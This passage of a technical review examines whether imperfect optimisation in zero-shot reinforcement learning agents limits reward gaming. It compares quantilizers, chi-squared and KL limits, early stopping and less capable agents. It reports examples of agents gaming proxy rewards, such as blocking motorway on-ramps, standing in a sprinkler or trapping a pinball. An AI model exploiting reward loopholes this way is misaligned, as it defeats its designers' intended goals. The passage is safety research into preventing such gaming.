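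Bendib and colleagues address a problem with random practice tasks rather than with overrated actions. In their account, such tasks barely distinguish one achievable behaviour from another, so training noise hides the differences. Their behavioural task sampling draws practice tasks from recorded behaviour instead. It improved scores in 13 of 15 comparisons and left the other two about the same. Mixing random tasks back in generally lowered the scores again.

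Smith and Winkler's simulation suggests that the two faults are nevertheless related. The variance of returns falls roughly twentyfold between 50 and 1,000 dimensions, which would cut typical gaps between policies by a factor of about 4.5. If the estimation errors stayed the same, a gap of 2 would shrink to roughly 0.4, the chance of choosing the best of three options would fall from 92% to 50%, and the disappointment would rise from 0.21 to 0.78. Behavioural task sampling would keep the gaps large, while the conservative methods reduce the errors. The sampling does not by itself stop a policy from choosing unrecorded actions while practising those tasks.

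### When errors displace gaming, and when repairs bring it back

An agent that selects actions it overrates fails through model error, and often earns little proxy reward. This fits the hypothesis that imperfect optimisation redirects optimisation pressure without weakening it. But this redirection could still prevent some reward gaming, since an agent that follows a worthless policy by mistake is not exploiting a loophole.

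Extending the earlier example shows how much protection this might give. In that example, the best honest policy earns a proxy return of 40 and the best gaming policy earns 48. The agent knows the value of its familiar policies exactly. It also has 100 unfamiliar policies that each actually earn 0, and its estimates of their returns have errors with a standard deviation of 20. A conservative version of the agent subtracts 30 from every unfamiliar estimate before choosing.

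In the first of the table's three situations, the reward has no loophole. In the second, the gaming policy is familiar, and in the third, it replaces one of the unfamiliar policies. The percentages are the chances that the agent chooses each kind of policy.

| Situation | Agent | Honest | Gaming | Worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loophole | Standard | 10% | – | 90% |
| No loophole | Conservative | 98% | – | 2% |
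| Familiar loophole | Standard | 0% | 44% | 56% |
| Familiar loophole | Conservative | 0% | over 99% | under 1% |
| Unfamiliar loophole | Standard | 3% | 46% | 50% |
| Unfamiliar loophole | Conservative | 84% | 13% | 2% |

The standard agent's errors do make gaming less likely, reducing it from a certainty to 44% when the loophole is familiar. But they reduce honest behaviour far more, to only 10% when the reward is accurate. This is because the gaming policy has a higher proxy return than the honest one, so fewer policies are overrated enough to beat it. A developer who relied on these errors to limit gaming would have to accept an agent that usually fails when the reward is accurate.

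The failures in the last column aren't necessarily harmless either. They earn no proxy reward, but the example doesn't specify their other effects. A household robot that overrates an untried movement might drop a pan of hot oil. A quantilizer avoids most such behaviour because it rarely takes actions that are rare in its base distribution, whereas the optimizer's curse biases an agent towards actions that are missing from its data.

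The proxy reward is also likely to be least reliable in these unfamiliar situations, since designers tend to check a reward against situations they know. An agent might enter one expecting an ordinary reward and set off a loophole that neither it nor the designer knew about. A zero-shot agent would not learn from this, because its networks no longer change, but a developer searching over task vectors could still select that behaviour for its high score.

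Repairing the errors makes the agent more useful and, if the loophole is familiar, more dangerous. The same penalty that raises honest behaviour from 10% to 98% raises gaming from 44% to almost 100%, because it removes the overrated policies that had interfered with both. BREEZE gives some indication that this could happen in practice. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues found that, once the method controlled the errors by restricting training to recorded actions, scores rose almost steadily as they made it aim closer to the best recorded value. Harder optimisation would presumably raise scores on a faulty reward too, though they tested only accurate ones.

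ZOL could also restore gaming because its search recovers fine detail in the reward that the standard task vector blurs, and that detail could include a small fault. In a test on a ring-shaped area, where most of the data came from near the inner edge, the standard task vector turned rewards shaped like a square or a cross into smooth blobs, while ZOL's search recovered the shapes.

When the loophole is unfamiliar, conservatism has the opposite effect and reduces gaming from 46% to 13%. The penalty lowers the agent's estimates for all unfamiliar policies, including the one that really would earn 48. The agent avoids that policy, like the worthless ones, because the data do not support it, not because it recognises the policy as undesirable.

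A conservative agent is therefore much more likely to game a faulty reward if the data contain the loophole. Records of ordinary operation might contain few examples of it, especially if people have removed the failures. RND data are more likely to include some, because the agent that collected them was rewarded for reaching states it could not predict, and simulator glitches are often hard to predict. VC-FB's largest improvement over the standard agent was also on the RND dataset.

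## How far a zero-shot policy departs from its data, and methods that limit this

Conservative training steers an agent away from actions missing from its data, but it does not limit how much more often the agent visits a state than the state appears in the data. A quantilizer's guarantee depends on such a limit, set relative to a base distribution. An FB agent follows a single fixed policy, so it cannot satisfy the limit over whole policies. It might satisfy the limit over states, with the data distribution ρ as the base distribution, if its time is spread across states roughly as the data are.

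### Measuring the departure

Let μ(s) be the share of its discounted time that a policy spends in state s. The density ratio for that state is

w(s) = μ(s) / ρ(s)

The largest w over all states corresponds to the quantilizer's 1/q. Another measure, the *chi-squared divergence*, takes every state into account:

χ² = (average of w(s)² over the data) − 1

Since w averages 1 over the data, χ² is the variance of w. It is 0 for a policy that visits each state as often as that state appears in the data. Capping w limits χ². If w never exceeds 10, then w² never exceeds 10w, which averages 10. χ² equals the average of w² minus 1, so it is at most 9.

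In a hypothetical environment with 100 equally common states, the proxy reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the others. One state does 100 units of harm per step. The designer cannot identify this state, and it may be the rewarded one.

| Policy | Proxy reward per step | Largest ratio | χ² | Largest possible harm per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits states as often as the data | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
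| Divides its time among ten states, including the rewarded one | 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Spends 80% of its time in the rewarded state and the rest evenly elsewhere | 0.8 | 80 | 63 | 80 |
| Stays in the rewarded state | 1 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

The policy in the third row has a shortfall of 20%, similar to the one that Touati and colleagues measured, and its largest possible harm is also 20% lower than the maximiser's. Capping the ratio at 10 cuts both the possible harm and the reward by 90%. The cap would not reduce the reward if ten states were rewarded equally, so the loss depends on how narrow the target is. For narrow targets, zero-shot agents tend to resemble the policy in the last row, because they follow the sharp policies that Ollivier described.

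The largest ratio bounds expected harm just as it does for a quantilizer:

expected harm ≤ largest ratio × average harm in the data

The corresponding bound for χ² is

change in expected harm ≤ √χ² × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of harm over the data. It follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the change is the average over the data of (w − 1) times the harm's deviation from its mean. In the example, the average harm is 1 and σ is about 9.95. At χ² = 99 the bound allows harm to rise by 99, which happens if the rewarded state is the harmful one. At χ² = 9 it allows a total of about 31, compared with 10 under the ratio cap, because a policy can spend 31% of its time in a single state without exceeding that divergence.

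The χ² bound still holds when harm can be negative, so hidden benefits do not invalidate it. But designers have to know σ, which may depend mostly on rare, extreme cases that nobody has examined.

Both bounds assume that harm depends on the current state. They cover the earlier medicine cabinet example if the state records whether the cabinet is open, because the robot that picked the best digit at each press has a ratio of about 10,000 for the open cabinet. Comparing visited states reveals a departure that builds up from small preferences and that a comparison of single actions can miss.

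### The agent's own estimate of the ratio

An FB agent already has an estimate of w. Touati and Ollivier define F(s₀, a₀, z)·B(s) as the successor measure divided by ρ, and Zheng and colleagues show that FB training amounts to a regression on this ratio. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns discounted steps into a share of time:

w(s) ≈ (1 − γ) · F̄(z)·B(s)

F̄(z) is the average of F over the agent's starting states and first actions.

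Suppose the household robot's data come 50% from the hall, 40% from the kitchen and 10% from its charger, and its policy spends 6, 3 and 1 discounted steps in these places respectively. F·B should then equal 6/0.5 = 12 in the hall, 3/0.4 = 7.5 in the kitchen and 1/0.1 = 10 at the charger. Multiplying by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives ratios of 1.2, 0.75 and 1, and χ² is 0.045, so this policy stays very close to the data.

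A developer could run this check on every new reward before letting the agent act, and ask a person to review any policy whose ratio was too high. The check would need no further training. ZOL, the method that corrects the choice of task vector, penalises similar ratios to improve returns, but nobody appears to have used such ratios to guard against faulty rewards.

The check relies on the same F and B whose errors are in doubt. Even a well-trained model underestimates the divergence, because of compression. In the two-room building with ten equally common states, a policy that stays in one state of room B has a ratio of 10 there and a χ² of 9. With one feature per room, F·B can at best approximate this as a ratio of 2 throughout room B, which gives a χ² of 1. The features do not distinguish states within a room, so they cannot represent this concentration, just as they could not represent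 the location of the fault.

The same calculation applies to learned features. FB implementations usually train the d features in B to be uncorrelated and equal in size. For a policy that stays in one state, the best estimate of χ² is then d − 1 when averaged over the data. With d = 50, the check would give about 49, although the true divergence is infinite for an agent that stands still in a continuous environment. A low estimate is therefore not evidence of safety, though a high one is still a reason for concern.

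The check also covers only recorded states. If an agent spent 30% of its time in states missing from the data, the true ratios over the recorded states would average 0.7 instead of 1. F and B are unlikely to reflect this, because every transition they are trained on leads to a recorded state. An average far from 1 would still indicate model error, as would the negative predictions that Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues found.

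In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) tested how well F·B predicts where policies go. In their simplest environment, the agent's first action picks a point on a plane and the agent stays there. They used F·B to weight the recorded states, estimated from these weights how well each policy would do on several objectives, and compared the estimates with actual performance. The rank correlation was 0.98 (nearly perfect) for an ordinary reward, but 0.09 for an objective that rewards spreading visits over as many states as possible.

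That second objective is the relevant one, because χ² also depends on how concentrated the visits are. Plain FB policies all go to nearly a single point in this environment, so there was little difference between them to predict. The researchers' own agents had widely varying policies, but the correlation for them was only 0.01. When the researchers trained a separate generative model to predict visits, the correlation for the same agents rose to 1.00. On simulated robots, F·B did about as well as the separate model on most tasks, so the failure may not be general. Still, it suggests that an accurate prediction of return is little evidence that the predicted ratio is accurate.

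### Penalising concentrated visits

Developers could also build the limit into training. Ollivier proposes maximising the average return minus a penalty for variance, so that the agent avoids doing very badly on some of the rewards it might have received. For the white-noise prior, this penalises χ².

Under that prior, the rewards in different states are independent, and the reward in state s has variance 1/ρ(s). A policy's average reward per step is the sum of μ(s)·r(s) over states. The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances:

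variance = Σ μ(s)² / ρ(s) = average of w(s)² over the data = χ² + 1

A policy that stays in one of 100 equally common states depends entirely on one uncertain reward, so it has a variance of 100, compared with 1 for a policy that follows the data.

This overstates the uncertainty, because the task vector z already determines part of the reward. In the two-room building, z fixes each room's average reward, so only differences within a room remain uncertain. Staying in one state of room B gives a variance of 8 instead of 10, and dividing time evenly among the room's five states reduces it to 0. Ollivier nevertheless suggests that penalising the whole of χ² may be safer, since z is usually estimated from a limited sample. Penalising the whole also makes the algorithm simpler.

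For an FB agent, the penalty is the variance of F̄(z)·B(s) over the data. Up to a constant factor, this is the divergence that the self-check computes. Training with this penalty could make the self-check less informative, because F and B might learn to predict spread-out visits for a policy that still goes to one place. Ollivier raises a related concern that, in methods that first learn a policy and then estimate its visits, penalising the estimate would only distort it. He expects the penalty to be more straightforward in FB, but his paper contains no experiments.

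### Chi-squared limits and faulty rewards

Ollivier's penalty addresses reward detail lost in compression, and assumes that the original reward is correct. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) arrive at the same divergence by assuming that the reward is wrong. They call a reward function a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent that optimises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. In one example, the proxy is the average speed of traffic, and the true reward falls as commuting time rises. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. An agent that optimises the proxy makes self-driving cars block the motorway's on-ramps, which speeds up traffic on the motorway but leaves the cars behind them waiting indefinitely.

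Their theorem sets a minimum for the true reward. With k as the correlation, and each gain over the base policy measured in standard deviations of the reward concerned, it is

true gain ≥ (1/k) · (proxy gain − √((1 − k²) · χ²))

The χ² bound on harm explains why. The proxy has a part that follows the true reward, with weight k, and an uncorrelated error, with weight √(1 − k²). Moving away from the base policy can raise the average error by at most √χ² standard deviations. Any proxy gain beyond what the error can contribute must come from the true reward.

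If k is 0.8 and χ² is 9, the error can account for 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 standard deviations of proxy gain. An agent with a proxy gain of 2.5 then has a true gain of at least 0.7/0.8 ≈ 0.88. If its proxy gain is a fifth smaller, at 2.0, but its visits are just as far from the base, the guaranteed true gain falls to 0.25. At 1.5 there is no guarantee. A shortfall in proxy gain therefore weakens the guarantee unless the agent also stays closer to the base. The guarantee is weakest for an agent that departs far from its data and still earns little proxy reward, because error could explain all of that reward.

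Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on χ² divergence in simulations. In the glucose task, the policy controls insulin doses for patients with diabetes, and the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. In the pandemic task, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out political costs. In the tomato task, a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered. The table gives the true reward.

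| Task | Proxy without a penalty | Base policy | χ² penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than its base policy. Penalising changes in single actions prevented this, but brought no improvement over the base policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks. In the glucose task, slightly reducing every insulin dose barely changes any single action, but over many doses it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visited states depends on the glucose level itself. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which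 a designer would not know without being able to measure the true reward.

These agents learned by acting in their environments, so the results show that limiting χ² can prevent reward gaming, but not whether a zero-shot agent would stay within such a limit. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that algorithms for learning from fixed datasets might also avoid reward hacking, but leave that to future work. The agents they tested also had sensible base policies, such as a model of human driving. If a zero-shot agent's data come from random exploration, the theorem guarantees only that the agent does better than random exploration.

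Zero-shot agents have the practical advantage that their data exist before anyone writes the reward. A designer could therefore ask people to judge a sample of recorded states and measure how well those judgements correlate with the proxy. That would give an estimate of k before the agent acts.

### Rare, extreme errors and the KL penalty

Developers more often limit an agent's departure with the *KL divergence*, which is the average of ln w over the agent's own visits. For an agent that stays in one of 100 equally common states, this divergence is ln 100 ≈ 4.6, whereas χ² is 99. Because the logarithm grows slowly, a policy can make a rare event much more common with little increase in KL divergence.

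Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL limit may not prevent reward gaming. They write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error, and suppose that the error is *heavy-tailed* under the base policy, meaning that extreme values are more common than in any exponential distribution. Then for any proxy reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy within the limit earns that reward. If the true utility is not heavy-tailed, such a policy need not have higher true utility than the base policy.

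The proof moves a small amount of probability onto extreme errors. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so errors above a million have a probability of 1 in 10¹⁸. A policy that raises this probability to 1 in 10,000 increases its average proxy reward by at least 100 with a KL divergence of only about 0.003, but its χ² divergence is about 10¹⁰. The error's standard deviation is about 0.87, so a policy with a χ² divergence of at most 9 could raise the average error by no more than 2.6.

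Kwa and colleagues note that the problem also affects KL penalties on visited states. They prove a similar result for an agent that picks at random among all options above a threshold. If the errors have sufficiently heavy tails and are independent of the true utility, the utility of the agent's choices falls to the average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer also has such a threshold, so lowering q could eventually remove its benefit, although the bound on harm would remain.

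The catastrophe cannot occur when the reward is bounded, as in the usual robot benchmarks, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. A KL penalty can still work when the reward is unbounded. If the error and the utility are independent and have light tails, and utility has no upper limit, true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues found that two language reward models appeared to have light tails, but they doubt that real errors are independent of utility. Laidlaw and colleagues found that KL penalties on visits also prevented most reward hacking in their experiments, but in the traffic task the version that used states alone gave very different results from run to run.

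For a zero-shot agent, the risk depends on the rewards people supply. If a broken sensor occasionally reports a reward of a million, those readings could dominate the task vector z. Clipping rewards to a fixed range before computing z would remove these extremes, but the agent could still game faulty rewards within that range.

### One step beyond the recorded behaviour

Some zero-shot methods depart less from their data by design. Zheng and colleagues propose *one-step FB*, which learns the successor measure of the behaviour that produced the data instead of a new one for each task vector. Given a reward, the agent takes the action that would have the highest value if the recorded behaviour continued afterwards. Training therefore never evaluates actions that the agent itself would prefer, which removes the loop that inflates errors in ordinary FB. In small test problems, one-step FB converged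 to errors about 100,000 times smaller than those of FB. On ten control benchmarks, two of them image-based, its zero-shot performance was 24% higher on average.

One-step FB improves on the recorded behaviour only once, while standard FB looks for a policy that is optimal under its own predictions. One-step FB therefore optimises less completely in theory, yet it scores higher. Part of standard FB's shortfall thus disappears when the agent attempts less optimisation, which is evidence against reading that shortfall as a sign of mild optimisation.

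However, one step of improvement does not cap the density ratio, because the agent applies that improvement in every state. Suppose the recorded behaviour is pressing random digits on the medicine cabinet. After a correct first digit, the chance of opening it is 1 in 1,000 if the remaining digits are random. After any other first digit, the chance is zero. An agent with accurate estimates will therefore press the correct digit each time until the cabinet opens, and the ratio is again about 10,000. In practice, estimation errors could hide a difference as small as 1 in 1,000, so the agent might miss a loophole that takes several precise steps, but it would find one that random behaviour triggers often.

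The quality of the base also depends entirely on who or what collected the data. If harmful states make up 0.1% of the data, a ratio cap of 10 lets the agent spend at most 1% of its time in them. If they make up 10%, which is plausible for data from an agent that seeks out unfamiliar states, the same cap lets the agent spend all its time in them. So even one-step FB with a cap would be unsafe on such data.

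### Softer choices

*Soft FB*, developed by Bagatella and colleagues, limits optimisation by also rewarding the agent for varying its actions. The length of the task vector sets the weight of this extra reward. At length 0 the agent ignores the task and acts at random, and at length 1 it follows only the task reward. This lets a designer choose how strongly the agent optimises, which other FB methods do not allow. The table gives average returns in four simulated environments.

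| Length of z | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 123 | 77 | 171 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 622 | 313 | 681 | 224 |
| 0.5 | 688 | 399 | 696 | 350 |
| 0.75 | 698 | 440 | 687 | 472 |
| 1 | 702 | 446 | 668 | 522 |

Setting the length to half its maximum lowers the return by only 2% on the walker but by a third in the maze. On the quadruped, the softer policies do slightly better. The return lost by using softer policies therefore varies as much as the return lost by using a ratio cap.

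However, softness pulls the agent towards random actions rather than towards the data. A soft policy keeps some chance of taking every action, including those that nobody would take. Random motor commands are a poor base distribution for a robot holding a pan of hot oil, even if the people in the recordings were careful. Softness at each step also does not limit the ratio over visited states, because small preferences can accumulate across steps.

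Soft FB could still help to impose a limit. A standard FB agent can only optimise a weighted sum of visits, whereas χ² depends on their squares. Standard FB also tends to produce deterministic policies, but in an environment where an agent picks one state and stays there, only a random choice can keep the ratio low. Bagatella and colleagues prove that, with exact training and enough dimensions, soft FB includes a nearly optimal policy for any differentiable function of the visits. Proxy return minus a χ² penalty is such a function, apart from technicalities where the divergence is infinite. A designer could specify this objective once the reward is known and search over z for the best policy.

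A related objective asks the agent to match the visits of an expert whose actions include random noise. On the walker, the KL divergence over states and actions was 1.5 for the best soft FB policy and 9.4 for standard FB. Over states alone, the divergences were 5.3 and 5.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from matching the expert's randomness, whereas a safety bound on states requires the agent to visit the same states. In the other three environments, the improvement over states was larger but still modest. The search would also have to rely on predicted visits, so it would be subject to the same errors as the self-check unless the developer trained a separate model.

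### Choosing among recorded outcomes

*Distributional successor features* represent the whole range of discounted feature sums that can follow from a state under the behaviour in the data, rather than only their average. Given a reward, the agent picks the sum with the highest value and uses another learned model to choose actions that lead to that sum.

This keeps the agent from aiming at outcomes that are impossible given the data, but it does not cap the ratio. If one recorded attempt in 10,000 ends with the robot gaming its reward, and this outcome has the highest value, the agent will aim for it every time.

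The design could easily become a quantilizer, however. Instead of taking the best outcome, the agent could sample one from the top 1% of those it predicts. No outcome would then be more than 100 times as likely as in the data, provided that the learned distribution was accurate and the agent reliably achieved the outcome it sampled and kept to it for the whole task. If the agent sampled again at every step, these factors of up to 100 would multiply. This is an inference from how the method works. Sampling this way would still give no protection if the recorded behaviour were itself unsafe.

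### Staying close to human movement

Meta Motivo, an FB agent that controls a simulated human body, uses more trustworthy data. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) describes its training method, FB-CPR, which trains the agent in the simulator while keeping its behaviour close to recordings of human movement that contain no rewards. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) explains that the method relies on a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the recorded behaviour. This gives the agent an incentive to behave in ways that the discriminator cannot distinguish from a person's.

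Staying close to the data need not reduce performance. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) lists scores for eight crawling tasks, on which FB-CPR averages about 75 and plain FB about 11. FB-CPR scored higher on all eight, although ground movements are among its weaknesses. The paper treats FB-CPR as an upper reference rather than a direct competitor, so the size of the gap does not isolate the contribution of the human data.

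Laidlaw and colleagues also used a discriminator to estimate χ², since its output reveals the ratio of a state's frequency under the agent to its frequency in the data. The discriminator learns from states that the agent actually visits, so it avoids the circularity of using F and B to check themselves. But penalising the logarithm of the ratio amounts to a KL penalty, which has the weakness that Kwa and colleagues describe, and even a χ² penalty only discourages large ratios. FB-CPR balances closeness to human movement against other training objectives and does not guarantee a maximum ratio. Its developers acknowledge that they still lack a theoretical understanding of the method's components, and that the agent sometimes moves unnaturally, particularly when it falls or stands.

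Human recordings contain little of the flailing that fills exploratory data, so the average harm of the base is probably low. This applies only to harm that the recorded states can show, and Meta Motivo receives information only about its own body, not its surroundings. Swinging an arm is an ordinary human movement, so its density ratio would be close to 1 even if the arm hit someone standing nearby.

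## Experiments on weak optimisation of flawed rewards

No published study appears to have given a zero-shot agent a deliberately faulty reward and then measured its performance on the intended one. Much recent work tries to make agents follow the given reward more closely. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) looks for a better way to turn a reward function into a task vector. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot (2026) lets the agent discover the reward by acting, for cases where a user can react to its behaviour but cannot supply a list of rewarded states. Either improvement would also help an agent follow a faulty reward.

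The remaining evidence is indirect and mostly comes from other kinds of agent. Whether it applies to zero-shot agents depends on what the researchers weakened.

### A humanoid judged by people

The closest thing to a direct test is an evaluation of Meta Motivo, the FB agent that learned partly from recordings of human movement. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* tests it on 45 rewards for tasks such as jumping, crouching and moving forward. The paper compares Meta Motivo with conventional agents, each trained on one of these rewards with an algorithm called TD3. Meta Motivo earned 61% of TD3's reward on average, but this ranged from about 1% on one rotation task to slightly over 100% on one arm-raising task.

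Fifty people then compared clips of the two agents. They judged that both solved the reward-based tasks about equally often, but rated Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. The developers attribute this difference to rewards that left out how a person would move. If they also wanted human-like movement, they got more of it from Meta Motivo, even though it earned much less proxy reward.

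That result would be expected from mild optimisation, since Meta Motivo earns less reward than TD3. But its training, unlike TD3's, also pushed it towards human movement, and its developers attribute the result to the human recordings.

*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) compares Puppeteer, a humanoid agent whose low-level controller learned from human motion recordings, with TD-MPC2, a conventional agent trained without them. The two earned similar rewards overall, but a large majority of participants found Puppeteer's movement more natural and none preferred TD-MPC2's. On a stair-climbing task, TD-MPC2 earned more reward by rolling up the steps, while Puppeteer walked. Human data can therefore make movement more natural without much loss of reward, so Meta Motivo's lower reward may have contributed nothing to how natural its movement looked.

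Meta Motivo's weaker optimisation also made it less successful when the task was to reach a particular pose. On the automatic measure, TD3 succeeded 98% of the time and Meta Motivo 48%. Human judges put Meta Motivo's success rate somewhat higher and TD3's somewhat lower, but TD3 still succeeded more often.

A better test would keep the human data fixed and vary only how far the agent's reward falls short of TD3's. A larger version of Meta Motivo earned 72% of TD3's reward, compared with 61% for the smaller version. Showing judges the behaviour of both versions on rewards with known faults would come closer to isolating the effect of the shortfall.

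### Quantilizers trained on human play

Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that a maximiser could game. The base distribution came from recordings of people playing. Carey and a student volunteer made the recordings for Mountain Car and Hopper, and those for Video Pinball came from a public dataset.

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by proxy return and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q. An imitator learned from all the recordings. The maximisers learned by trial and error from the proxy reward, without using the recordings. The table shows how the maximisers behaved and compares the quantilizers' intended reward with the imitator's.

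| Task and recordings | Proxy reward | Intended reward | Maximiser | Quantilizers against imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 901 | Being far to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper, 3,835 | Leaning forward at the ankle | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
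| Video Pinball, 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

All three maximisers earned a high proxy reward and a low intended reward, and the quantilizers beat them on every task. Quantilization clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, and only at the smallest q, although Carey claims in the abstract that it outperforms the baselines.

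Selection helps when the recordings with the highest proxy return are also better by the intended measure. In Hopper they were, because people who leaned further forward also tended to perform better. The maximiser made the robot lean so much further than any player had that it fell. In Video Pinball, even the proxy reward showed no clear trend as q fell, although selection was meant to raise it. The small sample may be one reason, since the top 1% of 380 games is only about four.

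The theoretical guarantee did not predict where quantilization would work best. Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball meets the guarantee's condition that the hidden part of the reward can never be positive. Carey points out that the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, but these networks only approximated one from a limited number of recordings. The guarantee also concerns the worst case, and the players' ordinary behaviour was apparently good enough that imitation was hard to improve on.

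Carey weakened selection by using a quantilizer, which copies only behaviour that people had already shown. An FB agent also falls short of the optimum, but not because of such a restriction. If it learned from the same Hopper recordings and received the same proxy, it would look for the policy with the greatest predicted lean, including policies that combined recorded movements in ways no player had tried. It might fail to find one, but nothing in its training would limit it to the level of the players' best games.

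A direct test on these tasks would also be fairly easy to run. Researchers could pretrain an FB agent on Hopper, give it the reward for leaning, and record the predicted proxy return, the realised proxy return and the intended return. They could then increase the shortfall in different ways, for example by giving one set of agents fewer dimensions and another set less data, and see whether either change reduced gaming.

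### Stopping at the right time

Carey's results fit an older observation that optimising a faulty reward often helps at first and does harm later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model (a network that scores answers in place of a person) to stand for the intended reward, and trained smaller ones on its judgements to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, either by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, or by reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself.

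They measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in intended score followed simple curves:

best-of-n: intended gain = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: intended gain = d · (α − β · ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. With a larger β, the proxy's errors outweigh the benefit of optimising it sooner. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, even though the proxy score keeps rising.

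With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the optimiser chooses from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from either 12 or about 3.5 million answers gives a gain of 0.94. Weakening the optimiser therefore improves the intended score only if the optimiser has already passed the peak, and lowers the score if it hasn't.

Larger proxy reward models and more training data reduced the damage. Making the language model larger had less effect. A larger model gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with, but its intended score did not start to fall earlier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found similar declines in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model.

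Gao and colleagues weakened the optimisation by keeping the agent close to its starting point. With best-of-n sampling, a small n limits how much more likely any answer can become, and a small library of sampled policies has the same effect. A zero-shot agent's imperfect optimisation does not limit how much more likely an answer can become.

Stopping early can also come with a guarantee. Karwowski and colleagues derived one in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), after finding that the intended return eventually fell in about a fifth of their experiments on small environments. They describe a policy by the share of time it spends in each state. Return is linear in those shares, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in which the shares can change. Suppose that the proxy and intended directions differ by at most an angle θ, and that the next training step makes an angle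 φ with the proxy direction. The step's angle with the intended direction is then at most φ + θ, and the intended return must rise as long as

φ + θ < 90°

Training begins in the proxy direction, where φ is 0. It has to change direction when the policy reaches a limit, such as spending no time in some state. The rule is to stop training before the first step where φ + θ reaches 90°.

In an invented example, an agent divides its time between three places and can move freely between them. The proxy rewards for places A, B and C are 1, 0.8 and 0, and the intended rewards are 0.6, 1 and 0. The angle θ between the proxy and intended reward directions is about 34°, ignoring any constant added to the reward for every place. Starting from equal shares, the agent first moves its time out of C, mostly to A. When no time in C remains, it can earn more proxy reward only by moving time from B to A. That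 step makes an angle of 79° with the proxy direction, so the rule stops the agent before taking it.

| Policy | Time in A, B and C | Proxy reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Stopped by the rule | 56%, 44%, 0% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Full optimiser | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Agent that aims for A and sometimes misses | 91%, 0%, 9% | 0.91 | 0.55 |

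The second and fourth policies have the same 9% shortfall. Compared with the full optimiser, the agent that stopped in time serves the designer much better and the clumsy agent slightly worse. The rule works because training has so far moved only in directions that are safe for every intended reward within θ of the proxy.

When a standard FB agent receives a reward, it goes straight to the policy for its task vector instead of following such a path, and its errors resemble the misses in the last row. Soft FB comes closer, since lengthening its task vector moves it gradually from random actions towards full optimisation. A developer could stop partway, but the intermediate policies are not guaranteed to follow the path that the theorem requires. The developer would also need a reliable upper limit for θ, and a cautious limit could give up much of the available reward.

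*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy-gradient training, which repeatedly makes well-rewarded outputs more likely, and classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial. For instance, if the proxy reward undervalues mediocre outputs, training may move past them sooner and reach good ones faster. An error's category depends on the starting policy and the learning algorithm. A zero-shot agent should not get this benefit, because it does not learn from the reward. An error can only change which policy the agent selects.

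### Making the agent less capable

An agent may also avoid gaming because it lacks the skill. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) by varying the agent's network size, training time, action precision and observation quality. They used nine faulty rewards in four environments, including the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues later reused.

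More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less intended reward. In one version of the traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. Agents with smaller networks merged, while those with larger networks stopped the car on the on-ramp, which kept the other traffic moving quickly. In some cases the intended reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold, with no gradual decline beforehand to warn the designer.

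These experiments are the best evidence that incompetence can protect against reward gaming. A small network resembles an FB agent with a large approximation error, and coarse actions resemble its inability to move precisely. If a loophole requires more skill than the agent has, that lack of skill could explain both why the agent performs below the optimum and why it doesn't exploit the loophole.

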